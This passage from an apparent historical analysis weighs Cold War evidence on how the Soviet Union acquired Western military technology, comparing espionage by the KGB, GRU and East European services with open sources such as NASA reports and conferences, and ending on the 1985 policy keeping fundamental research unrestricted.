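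The *Penkovsky Papers* (1965), which came from a Soviet officer who had spied for the West two decades before Farewell, offers some independent support. It identified the KGB's part in the GKNT's work abroad, and the National Academies panel noted that Regnard's description was consistent with the book.

Another French official who studied Vetrov's papers complained that the West was "financing two military budgets". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he found it "more absurd" still that Soviet spies got their information largely from open sources. This need not contradict the Corson panel, which judged damage, not volume. The official gave no count, and "open" may have covered much more than journals. The magazine describes Line X piecing together weapon secrets from the open files of agencies such as NASA, and says the Soviets copied some weapons technology before anyone had classified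 it.

The 1987 Academy panel drew a different lesson from the Farewell affair. It reported that senior Western intelligence officials considered espionage the most valuable channel for Soviet military strength, followed by diversion and then by the acquisition of uncontrolled technology. The panel reached a similar view from the evidence it reviewed. This ranking is compatible with the French official's remark if the Soviets acquired most of their material openly but got most of the value from what they acquired secretly. However, the panel also asked the intelligence agencies to distinguish better between espionage, diversion and open acquisition. Five years after the Corson report, the agencies still did not sort their cases well enough for outsiders to test the ranking.

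The economist Philip Hanson, who was given access to some of the Soviet files in the mid-1980s, divided the channels differently. In *The Soviet Union's acquisition of Western technology after Stalin*, he calls a channel "negotiable" if the technology's owner takes part, as in a sale or a licence. Non-negotiable channels include espionage and taking apart a single foreign machine to copy it. The distinction matters to companies because it shows whether the owner agreed to the transfer. It does not show whether the information was secret, since a designer can copy a machine that his government bought legally.

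### What Mitrokhin and the Stasi files add

Vasili Mitrokhin, an archivist in the KGB's foreign intelligence directorate, brought a second body of KGB evidence to Britain in 1992. The University of Maryland's *Mitrokhin Archive* describes it as summarised notes on the files. The notes reached the West separately from Vetrov's papers, so agreement between the two would make forgery less likely. But the notes cannot be used to correct the KGB's exaggerations, because Mitrokhin was summarising the KGB's own records.

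According to the history wiki Fandom, the notes describe more than half of Soviet weapons as based on American designs. This claim needs particular caution because "based on" could mean anything from a complete copy to a borrowed component. The CIA, which had no wish to play down the problem, wrote in 1982 that Soviet reliance on Western technology had fallen since the 1950s and 1960s and that designers had become more selective. The claim also doesn't show how the Soviets obtained the designs, since they could have studied captured weapons, published descriptions or stolen plans.

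The best independent evidence comes from East Germany. The HVA, the foreign intelligence branch of the Stasi security ministry, recorded incoming material in a database called SIRA. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) used the scientific and technical part of SIRA to estimate how the material affected East German industry. That part lists 189,725 items from 1968 to 1989 and identifies 2,968 informants. Evaluators entered each item when it arrived, before factories or institutes had assessed it. The counts therefore come from an earlier stage than the VPK's results and depend less on later claims about the material's value.

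The East German system worked much like the Soviet one. In November 1986 Wolfgang Biermann of the optics and electronics company Carl Zeiss Jena applied to the Stasi for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip. The application's number identified the company and the target year. Two sources delivered a sample chip, logic technology and manufacturing information during 1988, but the order was recorded as only partly fulfilled. An order could remain incomplete after several deliveries, which is another reason to treat fulfilment rates with care.

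The priorities were similar too. The Pentagon's white paper reports that electronics and communications accounted for about half of the VPK orders filled in 1976–80. Of the SIRA items that Glitz and Meyersson could assign to an industry, about two-thirds concerned computers, electronics and office machines. Some of these items also belonged to other industries, so the two shares are not exactly comparable.

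SIRA gives some reason to doubt Weiss's claim that the heart of Soviet technology collection crumbled after the expulsions and never recovered. Line X may well have collapsed in Europe, but the Stasi's yearly intake had been rising since 1979 and kept rising, to a record 15,658 items in 1988. East European services already collected for Moscow, so the loss of Soviet officers did not end the supply. The database does not show how much of this material the Stasi passed on to Moscow.

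The East German evidence is less helpful on the division between open and secret sources. The historian Kristie Macrakis studied records of HVA agents, which the CIA had once held. According to Physics Today's *The Stasi spies in science*, she found that about 40 per cent of HVA sources in West German companies, research institutions and universities were stealing scientific and technical secrets. This figure is a share of agents, so it does not measure how much material they delivered or how much of it was secret.

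A count of items can be misleading about how much secret information an informant supplied. The most productive informant in SIRA, "Froebel", worked at the East German embassy in Washington and supplied 5,344 items between 1982 and 1989, or about 13 a week. The median informant supplied four. Someone at an embassy could collect published reports at that rate much more easily than company secrets, so much of Froebel's material may have been open, although the figures published from SIRA do not confirm this. The Stasi gave Froebel its highest grade for reliability, but that grade applied to the source and did not indicate whether the information was secret.

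## Which collectors delivered the technology that mattered most?

Counts like those in the Stasi's database show how much material informants delivered, but not how useful it was. The VPK's yearly reports, which reached the West through Vetrov, come closer to measuring usefulness. They recorded which acquisitions Soviet officials considered most important to military research projects, and which agencies obtained them.

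The Pentagon summarized these results in its white paper of September 1985. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, collectors fully satisfied more than 3,500 requirements in 1976–80. Soviet officials judged about 5 to 10 per cent of these, or 175 to 350, to be the most significant. The percentages in the table below come from the white paper, and the other columns apply them to 3,500 satisfied requirements.

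| Collectors | Share of all satisfied requirements | Share of the most significant | Requirements satisfied | Most significant | Most significant per 100 satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGB, GRU and East European services | 60–70% | about 90% | 2,100–2,450 | 160–315 | 6–15 |
| GKNT, Academy of Sciences and State Committee for Foreign Economic Relations | about 20% | about 5% | 700 | 9–18 | 1–3 |
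| Ministry of Foreign Trade | about 15% | about 9% | 525 | 16–32 | 3–6 |

The intelligence services' share of the most significant requirements was 1.3 to 1.5 times their share of all satisfied requirements. For the overt and academic collectors in the second row, the ratio was 0.25. A requirement that the intelligence services satisfied was therefore about five to six times as likely to be among the most significant as one that the overt and academic collectors satisfied, and two to two and a half times as likely as one that the Ministry of Foreign Trade satisfied.

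These ratios stay the same whether 5 or 10 per cent of requirements were most significant, because the change would affect every collector in proportion. Rounding affects them more. If the overt collectors' 5 per cent was really 4 or 6 per cent, the intelligence services' advantage over them could be anywhere from about four to seven and a half times. Even among the requirements the intelligence services satisfied, at least 85 in every 100 fell outside the top group.

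The table assumes that the white paper's shares for the late 1970s and early 1980s also hold for 1976–80 alone. It also gives every requirement equal weight, whether collectors satisfied it with one manual or a crate of equipment. Over those five years they delivered more than 400,000 documents and 30,000 pieces of hardware, or about 120 items for each satisfied requirement, although some of the material must have gone towards requirements that remained incomplete.

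The white paper describes the trade ministry's 9 per cent as a share of the "most critical" requirements, a phrase it uses elsewhere for an order's priority before collection began. Here the phrase probably refers to the most significant group, since the three shares then add up to roughly 100 per cent.

### Why the shares overlap

The shares need not add up to 100, because every agency that contributed to a requirement received credit for it. For example, the KGB, the GRU and the Ministry of Foreign Trade all received credit for fibreglass manufacturing technology that the Soviets used in high-pressure air tanks for submarines. In the column for the most significant requirements, the shares add up to 104.

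The figure of 90 per cent therefore measures the involvement of intelligence services. The white paper reached it by starting from 100 per cent and subtracting the acquisitions in which no intelligence service took part. An order would count towards the 90 per cent even if a KGB officer had played a minor part and trade officials had done most of the work.

However, this can't have exaggerated the intelligence services' share by much. Together, the trade ministry and the overt collectors took part in at most 14 per cent of the most significant acquisitions. Unless other bodies also played a large part, the intelligence services obtained at least 86 per cent without help from either. The white paper does credit unnamed "others" with a few acquisitions, including documents on NAVSTAR, the American satellite navigation system.

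### The VPK gave spies the harder targets

The intelligence services' higher rate may reflect the targets they were given rather than a better ability to recognise valuable technology. Soviet officials regarded Western defence contractors as difficult targets because of their security, so they gave most of the work against these firms to the KGB, the GRU and the East European services. A Soviet weapons designer would probably have been more interested in a contractor's plans for a new missile than in a conference paper, whoever delivered them.

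The ratio of five or six to one applies to this division of labour. If Western governments had shut down one channel, the VPK could have given some of that channel's orders to other collectors, so the ratio doesn't measure how much the Soviet Union would have lost.

The other collectors also obtained equipment with clear military uses. The GKNT, the Academy of Sciences and the State Committee for Foreign Economic Relations acquired a powerful acoustic vibrator that helped with sonars for submarines and ships. The Ministry of Foreign Trade acquired a complete set of equipment for making printed circuit boards, which the Soviets copied for 11 production lines in the missile, radar, and armour and electro-optics industries.

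### What Bell, Harper and Rotsch delivered

The white paper lists five spies who worked against Western defence contractors. William Bell, the radar specialist at Hughes Aircraft, is the best documented, because the CIA described his case in the 1982 paper that the Congressional Research Service reprinted.

Bell was short of money. His neighbour was a Polish intelligence officer posing as a vice president of Polamco, a machinery trader owned by the Polish government and incorporated in Illinois and Delaware. The two men shared an interest in sport, and their families became friends. Bell showed the officer a classified document to prove his credentials, and later passed him microfilm at meetings in the United States, Switzerland and Austria. Bell received $110,000 over three years for more than 20 highly classified reports.

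The reports covered weapons in service and others still in development, including the F-15 fighter's radar, a "quiet" radar for the B-1 and Stealth bombers, the Phoenix and Patriot missiles, and a towed sonar for submarines. Soviet engineers could adopt designs that the Americans had already proved and use the specifications to design countermeasures.

In 1982 the CIA predicted that Bell's information would save the Polish and Soviet governments "hundreds of millions of dollars" in research and development. The white paper's later estimate was several tens of millions of rubles. At the rate it used for research costs, about $1.60 to the ruble, 50 million rubles would be $80 million. The later estimate is probably much lower, although the two are not fully comparable, because the earlier one included Poland and extended further into the future. The later estimate is in rubles, which suggests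 that it came from Soviet records.

James Harper, an American electronics engineer, also worked for Polish intelligence, from 1971 to 1981. He had no direct access to the most important material, but his girlfriend, whom he later married, gave him access to missile-defence contracts at Systems Control Inc., a California company. He supplied dozens of documents on possible American defences against ballistic missiles and on ways of basing American long-range missiles.

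Harper's documents were useful mainly as a guide to what the United States might build. The VPK wanted this kind of information and approved more than 200,000 rubles, or about $560,000, for selected research documents on American missile-defence concepts. The white paper lists such documents among the significant acquisitions but does not connect them to Harper, although the subject matter fits.

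Manfred Rotsch spied for the KGB from 1967 to 1984, longer than Bell and Harper combined. He headed the planning department at Messerschmitt-Bölkow-Blohm, a West German aviation company, and passed on information about the Tornado, a combat aircraft that a European consortium built. The white paper does not estimate what his information was worth to the Soviets.

All three men had access to information that their employers or governments protected, and Soviet readers could not have obtained most of it from a library. But these cases cannot show how much espionage contributed overall. The National Academies panel on export controls cautioned that the few cases of espionage and diversion uncovered so far might not be representative of the rest.

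### The fighter-radar documents

The clearest large Soviet gain came from documents on the American F-18 fighter. Soviet officials estimated that these saved their aviation and radar industries about five years of development and 35 million rubles, which the white paper converts to $55 million. The labour saved was probably more than a thousand man-years.

The documents described the F-18's fire-control radar, which finds targets and guides weapons to them. Soviet engineers used it as the basis for "look-down/shoot-down" radars in their newest fighters. These radars can detect aircraft flying below the fighter, where ground echoes would otherwise hide them.

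The engineers adopted American methods of designing components, mapping terrain and sharpening the radar's resolution in real time. They also used the radar's fast Fourier transform algorithms, which quickly separate a signal into its component frequencies. This helps a radar find a moving aircraft, because the aircraft's motion shifts the frequency of its echo.

The Soviets also used documents on the F-18 and the older F-14 to start two long-term projects on a new radar-guided missile, and to write specifications for equipment to jam or deceive the American radars. The white paper describes in much more detail how the Soviets used these documents than how they used the memory tester, for which it names no weapon.

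The F-18 documents also saved nearly 90 times as much as the average satisfied requirement. Soviet ministries reported saving about 1.4 billion rubles in research costs for 1976–80, or roughly 400,000 rubles per satisfied requirement. This average is rough because the total covers only part of what the Soviets acquired, but the gap suggests that a small number of acquisitions produced much of the benefit. The table counts the most significant requirements, so it does not show such differences within that group.

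The white paper credits the KGB and the GRU with obtaining documents on the radars of the F-14, F-15 and F-18 but does not identify who supplied them. The National Academies panel named look-down/shoot-down radar as an example of technology lost through espionage. Bell is an obvious candidate for some of the material, since he sold reports on the F-15's radar, but the published list of his reports does not mention the F-18.

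The white paper gives similar estimates for Bell's reports and the F-18 documents, about five years and tens of millions of rubles each. The two estimates may partly describe the same gain, so adding them could count some of it twice.

### How did the GRU compare with the KGB?

The Farewell affair drew attention to the KGB, but the GRU was probably the more productive service in several fields. The white paper estimates how many more requirements the GRU satisfied than the KGB for five Soviet ministries:

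| Ministry's main products | GRU requirements satisfied for each one by the KGB |
|---|---|
| Communications equipment | 10 |
| Projectiles and explosives | 5 |
| Strategic missiles and space vehicles | 5 |
| Nuclear weapons and lasers | 2 |
| Radars and large computers | 2 |

The white paper attributes the GRU's success to its scientific orientation, a bolder style, and a better understanding of what the weapons designers wanted. Its officers also had a wider choice of cover jobs. Some worked for Aeroflot, the Soviet airline, or for the merchant fleet, which gave them ways to ship goods home. All Soviet military attachés belonged to the GRU.

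A simpler explanation of the GRU's lead is that it had about five times as many officers abroad as Line X. If every officer had satisfied the same number of requirements, the GRU would have led by about five to one. Per officer, the GRU did better than Line X only in communications equipment, and worse in lasers, nuclear weapons, radars and computers. But GRU officers had other duties besides collecting technology, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to them.

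The comparison also leaves out seven of the 12 ministries that sent requests to the VPK, including those for aviation and electronics. It therefore does not show which service satisfied more requirements overall, or more of the most significant ones.

The KGB's total also included work by other services. The white paper estimates that East European partners supplied a larger share of the KGB's collection than of the GRU's. It credits the KGB with documents on the Phoenix missile, but Bell sold Polish intelligence reports that covered the same missile. If the documents came from those reports, the list credits the KGB with a Polish success. The white paper also says that the East Europeans may have been better than the Soviets at acquiring the most important defence technology inside the United States.

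### How far can the 1985 figures be trusted?

The Pentagon wanted the white paper to win support for tighter controls, and Gates expected thousands of copies to go to defence contractors, foreign governments and others. According to The New York Times' *U.S. Says Soviet Copies Some Arms* (1985), Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, called the paper a strong argument for admitting fewer Soviet visitors, many of whom he believed were gathering military technology while posing as scientists, journalists or trade representatives.

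The paper appeared the day before arms talks resumed in Geneva and two months before a summit between Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Perle denied that officials had chosen the date to influence either. Grier (1985) reported in *Pentagon sheds light on how West's technology ends up in Soviet weapons* that Perle and his allies had also feuded for years with the Commerce Department, where officials thought tougher export controls would cost more in lost trade than they gained in security.

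These motives probably affected the paper's language and choice of examples more than its figures for each collector. French officials had seen the same Soviet records, so inventing numbers would have been risky. Some figures were also awkward for the Pentagon. The 5 per cent share for the overt and academic collectors gave little support to a campaign against scientific exchanges, although an intelligence officer posing as a visiting scientist would have counted towards the 90 per cent. The National Academies panel also pointed out that successful espionage could not justify stricter export controls, because such controls do little to stop spies.

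The ministries were tempted to exaggerate, but they may also have had a motive to understate. Stephen Meyer, who led a Soviet studies programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told The New York Times that he would expect the heads of the Soviet defence industry to understate what they had taken, since every success was an admission that they could not do the job without American help. Neither motive obviously favours one collector over another. It would matter more if evaluators rated secret material more highly simply because it was secret, since that would inflate the intelligence services' share.

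The money figures are less reliable. A congressional source warned Grier that converting rubles to dollars was tricky and that the real dollar values might be much lower. The white paper used about $2.80 to the ruble for purchases but $1.60 for research savings. Grier's article also misreported the VPK's yearly purchasing fund of half a billion rubles as the amount the Soviets saved each year. The shares in the table avoid this problem because they are based on the number of requirements.

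Like Inman's 70 per cent, however, the shares show who collected an item, not how. In February 1982 the CIA reported secretly on an agent who worked at an American company's overseas subsidiary. Over five years in the 1970s, the agent gave Moscow technical documents running to tens of thousands of pages, along with embargoed goods worth almost $25 million. This was both espionage and illegal trade, but in the VPK's statistics it would count only as the work of an intelligence service.

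Open sources could also yield important technology. The white paper lists seven scientific conferences that supplied useful data, some of which the Soviets rated among their most significant acquisitions. The KGB or the GRU was the collector in every case.

Published accounts sometimes omitted or changed the method of acquisition. The CIA's secret report attributed the Soviet acquisition of plans for the C-5A, a giant American transport aircraft, to industrial espionage. Its public version two months later mentioned only that Soviet designers had "ordered" such documents. In December 1984, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Soviets had acquired the same plans legally and without subterfuge.

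The same magazine article credited the KGB and the GRU with a lower share, about 70 per cent of the most significant military items. This would agree with the white paper's 90 per cent if the East European services had obtained the other 20 per cent. But the 70 per cent figure may instead have been mistakenly taken from the share for all satisfied requirements, which was 60 to 70 per cent. The article's statistics were not always precise. It gave totals of more than 30,000 samples and 400,000 documents for the five years ending in 1982, while the white paper gave the same totals for 1976–80.

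American intelligence agencies compared the methods in 1984, but only for space technology. They judged that, item by item, espionage had probably affected Soviet military programmes more directly and significantly than other methods had. But they also estimated that espionage had given the Soviets only a modest amount of classified and company information, and that other methods had contributed more to the space effort as a whole.

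That judgement is hard to reconcile with the white paper unless the intelligence services' 90 per cent includes valuable material that KGB and GRU officers obtained through illegal trade and open sources, as well as through espionage. Space may have been unusual, however, because NASA published so much of its work.

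## How much of what the Soviets collected was openly available?

The intelligence services were responsible for 90 per cent of the most significant acquisitions, but this share does not show how much of the material was secret, because a KGB officer could photocopy a public report just as a visiting scientist could. Accounts of Soviet "theft" often conflate who collected an item, whether the method was legal and whether anyone in the West had restricted it.

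In August 1986 the FBI arrested Gennadiy Zakharov, a Soviet employee of the United Nations, in New York for espionage. According to the Heritage Foundation's *At the U.N. Library*, Zakharov had bribed a student to steal microfiche, which are sheets of film carrying miniature copies of documents, from several libraries. But the Los Angeles Times' *Suit Seeks Data on Library User Probes by FBI* describes the information he wanted as unclassified. Other library users could have read it legally.

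### Counting the documents

The Office of the Secretary of Defense estimated that collectors acquired about 100,000 Western documents a year for the VPK. About 90 per cent were unclassified, and 10 to 20 per cent of those were under some other restriction, such as export controls or a company's own secrecy rules. In numbers, that gives:

| Status of the documents | Number a year |
|---|---|
| Classified | about 10,000 |
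| Unclassified, but restricted by a government or company | 9,000–18,000 |
| Unclassified and unrestricted | 72,000–81,000 |

Roughly three-quarters of the documents were therefore open to anyone who could find and pay for them. The New York Times reported that about a quarter of the material was secret or under export controls, which fits the 19 to 28 per cent in the first two rows.

According to the white paper, only about 20 per cent of these documents, or 20,000 a year, helped to transfer Western technology into military research. That is about as many as the classified and restricted documents combined, so the totals cannot show whether Soviet engineers relied mainly on secrets or on open reports.

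### The most significant items were mostly controlled

The proportions were reversed among the documents and hardware that the Soviets valued most. Western governments "probably" controlled about 76 per cent of these.

Controlled items were much rarer in the collection as a whole than among the most significant items. The VPK programme took in up to 10,000 pieces of hardware a year as well as the documents. Even if all that hardware and every restricted document had been controlled, they would have made up only 38,000 of 110,000 items, or about 35 per cent. A controlled item was therefore at least six times as likely as an uncontrolled one to be among the most significant.

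The remaining 24 per cent, which was uncontrolled, is almost five times the 5 per cent share of the overt and academic collectors, so other organisations must have obtained most of it. Intelligence services took part in all but about 10 per cent of the most significant acquisitions. Even if that entire 10 per cent was uncontrolled, the services must have helped to collect the other 14 per cent that was uncontrolled. On these figures, they helped to collect more than half of the valuable material that no Western government had restricted. The calculation is approximate because the 76 per cent is a share of documents and hardware, while the collectors' shares are of satisfied requirements.

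However, the uncontrolled 24 per cent includes more than published material. It also covers hardware, such as any instrument that a Soviet buyer could import without a licence, and company secrets that no government had restricted, which a spy might have had to steal. Open literature could have supplied anything from a very small share of the most significant items to nearly a quarter of them, and the published statistics do not narrow the range.

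### NASA reports and the Soviet shuttle

The best-known example of the importance of open sources is the Soviet space shuttle, Buran, which made a single uncrewed flight in November 1988. In a white paper, the Office of the Secretary of Defense reported that NASA documents and NASA-funded contractor studies were the most important Soviet source of unclassified aerospace material from the mid-1970s to the early 1980s. The documents covered the American shuttle's airframe, materials, flight computers and propulsion, and some included computer programs for analysing the design. According to the white paper, they saved Soviet military industries millions of rubles and years of research and testing.

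*Theft, the sincerest form of flattery*, in The Space Review, concludes that the Soviets benefited substantially from American data in building their shuttle, Buran, and apparently took it from commercial databases. According to the article, Buran had a similar outer shape to the American shuttle but was not a simple copy, because it did not carry heavy rocket engines in its tail, which completely changed how it flew.

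The white paper nevertheless credits the KGB with the documents on the shuttle's systems and heat shielding. If those came from the databases too, an intelligence service collected some of the most useful open material in the VPK's records. Later accounts have tended to mention the spying but not the databases. Discover's *Real-Life Rogue One* says KGB spies "systematically stole" the designs, and National Geographic reports that Buran's designers acquired the American specifications "through espionage". Readers of either could easily assume the specifications were secret.

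Some of the shuttle material may have been harder to get. The VPK approved more than 50,000 rubles, or about $140,000, for documents on the orbiter's control system. This was far more than a published report would normally cost, but it was a spending limit, so the Soviets may have paid less.

Weiss, however, lists the Soviet shuttle among the achievements of the American deception programme, writing that it "was a rejected NASA design". He gives no details, and if he meant that the Americans had planted the basic design, the dates make that unlikely. Weiss proposed the deception in January 1982, but the Soviet leadership had approved Buran on 17 February 1976, according to The Space Review's *Target Moscow (part 2)*. The 1976 decree already called for a craft that could carry 30 tons into orbit and bring 20 tons back, close to the American shuttle's capacity. Buran also resembled the shuttle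 that NASA actually built. Planted documents could have misled Soviet engineers on particular components, but open information better explains the overall resemblance.

Public information may also have influenced the decision to build Buran, partly because Soviet analysts misread it. NASA had announced plans for 60 shuttle launches a year and promised to cut launch costs tenfold. Yuri Mozzhorin, who headed a leading Soviet space institute, later recalled that his researchers had calculated no savings. They inferred that the shuttle's real purpose was military, perhaps to test laser weapons in orbit and bring them back for adjustment. It is unclear whether they finished this work before the 1976 decree. The Space Review's account suggests that scattered reporting and poor translations contributed to Soviet suspicions.

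Richard Perle, who presented the white paper to reporters, gave another example of NASA's openness. He told The New York Times that the Soviets had copied an unusual NASA wing design for the An-72, a short-runway transport aircraft that first flew in 1977. Perle wanted tighter controls, and the newspaper reported no Soviet document confirming the copying.

### Report services, databases and conferences

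NASA published government engineering reports, and the National Technical Information Service, part of the Commerce Department, sold unclassified reports from many agencies and their contractors. The Office of the Secretary of Defense found that the service's database contained documents on the design, evaluation and testing of American weapons, including the Sidewinder and Redeye missiles, the F-15 fighter and the B-52 bomber.

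Electronic databases helped Soviet collectors find such reports more quickly. Each abstract was unclassified, but the white paper warned that a large set of them might reveal sensitive facts about American strategic strengths and weaknesses. It suggested screening the entries or giving access only to American and allied defence contractors, but conceded that this might also hold back American research. These passages are good evidence that the Soviets wanted the reports, but weaker evidence of military benefit, because the shuttle is the only particular Soviet system they connect to the reports.

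VPK records from the late 1970s to the early 1980s listed at least 35 conferences around the world as possible sources of data for particular military problems. The white paper ranks seven meetings by how significant the Soviets considered the data from each.

An International Radar Conference gave the Soviets improved circuit designs for over-the-horizon radars and for satellite radars that build a detailed image from echoes gathered along their path. A conference on integrated optics helped them develop a new class of devices for fibre-optic communications. Material from other meetings helped with radars for detecting low-flying targets, fuzes that detonate near a target, and nuclear reactors for use in space.

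The Soviets estimated that data from these seven conferences saved them millions of rubles and roughly 100 man-years of work. The data evidently helped Soviet weapons research, but it saved perhaps a tenth as much labour as the F-18 radar documents.

The white paper does not say whether the KGB and GRU officers who collected this data relied only on the published papers or also questioned speakers in private. Speakers could have shared know-how that never appeared in print, so the savings may not have come from the papers alone.

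### More universities on the target list

In 1982 American intelligence agencies told the Corson panel that Soviet interest in universities was growing. Soviet collection orders later confirmed this. The Office of the Secretary of Defense reported that the number of American academic centres named in the orders rose from about 20 in the late 1970s to more than 60 in the early 1980s.

Part of this increase may reflect a larger programme, since the number of VPK requirements was growing fast enough to double in five years. But the number of universities involved tripled over a similar period, which suggests that the VPK was also looking more widely.

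The VPK mostly wanted applied technology and engineering from universities, not basic research. Its orders named Carnegie-Mellon, Michigan, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and others for strong, heat-resistant alloys and metal powder processing. They named Princeton, Stanford and the California Institute of Technology for research on aerodynamics at and above the speed of sound. The VPK wanted work on hydraulic controls from Kansas, Ohio State and Penn State, partly for the Soviet shuttle.

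MIT was a particularly frequent target. It ranked 71st by contract value among the 100 largest American defence contractors of 1983, but 13th by how often the Soviets identified it as a source of needed technology, ahead of Hughes Aircraft and IBM. MIT's place among these contractors shows that university research included a good deal of work for the military.

The orders show what the VPK wanted but not what it obtained. The white paper found a rough match between the research the Soviets wanted from each university and the backgrounds of visiting Soviet-bloc scientists, but acknowledged that little data showed particular visitors had orders to collect for military projects. Scientists in the same field tend to visit the same laboratories, so such a match would be likely even if none of the visitors had been collecting for the VPK.

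### How Soviet scientists read foreign research

Much Soviet reading of foreign science took place outside the VPK programme. The All-Union Institute of Scientific and Technical Information (VINITI) published an abstract journal in which Soviet researchers could find out what had appeared elsewhere. *Science Reference Guides*, which describes the journal after the Cold War, reports that it covered about one million publications, a good portion of them foreign.

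Researchers could learn from the journal that an article existed, but obtaining the article was harder. Parrott (1981), in *Information Transfer in Soviet Science and Engineering*, a RAND study for the Pentagon's research agency, praised the comprehensive Soviet abstracts but found serious problems in delivering the documents. To save foreign currency, the Soviet Union bought only some foreign journals, and limited numbers of copies of important ones. Libraries lacked copying machines and skilled staff, and institutes outside the main cities had the most difficulty. As a result, several fields, though not all, were slow to take in foreign work.

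Parrott found strong evidence that the Soviet Union did not immediately absorb everything the United States published, though American officials often assumed it did. But he studied the national information system, and weapons design institutes may have received foreign material sooner than other institutes.

Soviet researchers also had no way to search computerised databases interactively when Parrott was writing. This and the shortage of foreign currency and copying machines help explain why Soviet intelligence officers took an interest in material that anyone could read. American databases offered a way to search, and stolen microfiche did not have to be copied or paid for.

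### The FBI goes to the library

Zakharov's arrest led the FBI to pay more attention to technical libraries in New York. FBI officials told the Los Angeles Times that they had watched libraries and their users since 1962. Under the Library Awareness Program, agents asked librarians to report users who might be working for hostile powers.

One of the FBI's two main reasons for concern was large-scale theft. The Heritage Foundation quotes the FBI as reporting that Soviet intelligence officers and their agents, encouraged by KGB headquarters, had stolen "hundreds of thousands of items of microfiche" from specialised libraries to avoid the trouble of copying and returning them.

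The other concern was recruitment. William Sessions, the FBI's director, told a House subcommittee that hostile services were recruiting sources in libraries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Libraries and Gumshoes*. A student who began by fetching public reports might later take a job with access to secrets, so there was reason to watch the recruiters even if the reports were harmless.

Librarians objected strongly, and in July 1988 the American Library Association's council passed a resolution calling for the FBI programme to stop, according to College & Research Libraries News. The FBI had said the programme was limited to the New York area. The head of a research libraries' association contradicted this in Congress, testifying that 18 libraries had reported approaches from the FBI, the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported.

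The library cases show that Soviet intelligence considered open technical literature worth some risk and effort. None of these accounts connects the stolen microfiche to a weapon, so it is unclear from them what Soviet intelligence gained.

### Why open sources yielded fewer critical items

Western governments tried to keep their most sensitive military information out of open sources. If they had any success, controlled material would make up a large share of the most significant Soviet acquisitions, even if Soviet readers had found everything of value in the open literature.

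Suppose 100 Western documents would each give Soviet weapons designers an important advantage, and governments classify 80 of them. Soviet readers find all 20 open documents, and spies obtain 60 of the 80 secret ones. Secret documents would then make up 75 per cent of the important acquisitions, almost the same as the white paper's 76 per cent. Yet the Soviets would have obtained all of the important published documents and only three-quarters of the classified ones.

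Deutch and colleagues also reported that the Soviets tried open sources first, which would have strengthened this effect. A designer who found an answer in a foreign journal would have had little reason to ask the VPK for it. The VPK did order some open documents, but its records probably leave out much of what Soviet engineers learned from ordinary reading.

The low share for open sources reflects what the Soviets gained under the secrecy rules of the time, which had already removed much of the most dangerous material from public view. It therefore does not show that publishing classified weapons data would have been safe.

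Soviet collectors could try to get documents before officials restricted them, so the rules may not have been tight enough. Chronicles, an opinion magazine that sided with the FBI, quoted a description of Soviet library work that included obtaining information "before its components can become classified or restricted". The magazine is a weak source on Soviet intentions, but the tactic would have made sense, because restricting a report would not recover a copy already in Moscow.

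The published VPK figures don't show which open documents helped the Soviets or whether other countries published the same information. Officials would have needed to know both to judge whether a new restriction was worthwhile.

### Does this contradict the Corson panel?

The evidence of Soviet collection from open sources mostly does not contradict the panel, because the panel judged scientific communication, not everything that was unclassified. Much of the strongest evidence comes from contractor studies of the shuttle and test reports on missiles, which are engineering documents that happened to be public. They are weak evidence about the danger of university research or scientific journals. The figure of 72,000 to 81,000 open documents a year does not contradict the panel either, since it measures volume.

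Presenting a paper at a radar conference is scientific communication in any ordinary sense, and Soviet evaluators considered some of the results highly significant. In 1982 the panel had seen no documented case of a loss through scientific communication, but by 1985 the published record contained at least a few plausible ones.

The panel's conclusion that the share was very small still seems right for basic research and universities. The Soviets mostly wanted applied engineering from the universities, and the savings they attributed to the seven conferences were modest. But the conclusion should not be extended to all open technical information, which included the shuttle documents and may have supplied a substantial part of the 24 per cent of the most significant items that no government had restricted.

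### The White House keeps fundamental research open

Days after the Pentagon published a white paper with its evidence of Soviet collection from open sources, President Reagan adopted a policy of leaving most research unrestricted. The defense secretary released the white paper on 18 September 1985, according to *U.S. is gold mine of facts for Soviets* (1985), an Associated Press story printed in the University Daily Kansan the next day. The new policy, National Security Decision Directive 189, is dated 21 September, and the White House announced it on 27 September, according to the Reagan Library (1985). Some accounts date the directive itself to 25 or 27 September, probably because that was when the writers learned of it.

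The directive was not a response to the white paper. In *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, a column for the American Institute of Physics' magazine, IBM's chief scientist Lewis Branscomb wrote that the White House science office had worked on the issue for two years.

The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985) cites the Corson panel's main finding. The policy calls research at universities and federal laboratories a "small but significant target" of Eastern-bloc intelligence and warns that the problem could grow as universities work more closely with industry.

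Under the directive, the results of federally funded fundamental research were to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If an agency believed a project needed protection, it was to classify the project, and to make that decision before awarding the money. The directive defined fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish, excluding industrial development, design and production.

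This definition made the policy easier to reconcile with the Pentagon's evidence. Much of the material flagged in the white paper, including weapons test reports and contractors' design studies, probably fell outside it. The government could screen those documents more carefully and still leave physics departments free to publish. Applied research was a harder case, because the directive protected it if scientists normally published the results, but it was also what the VPK most wanted from universities.

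Branscomb welcomed the policy. He thought no policy could let fundamental knowledge flourish while stopping its spread to adversaries, and that the president was wise not to look for one. But he pointed out that the directive allowed restrictions under existing laws, including the export-control acts. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, also found a loophole in the directive and the memorandum that officials circulated with it. How open unclassified research would remain therefore depended partly on export regulations that the Commerce Department was still rewriting.

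## How much came through legal sales and diverted trade?

The VPK's statistics do not include most of the trade in goods that export controls were mainly meant to limit. The VPK ordered single items for study, while a separate programme, run largely through the Ministry of Foreign Trade, bought equipment in bulk for factories. The Office of the Secretary of Defense judged the two programmes comparable in scope but published no Soviet totals for the trade programme.

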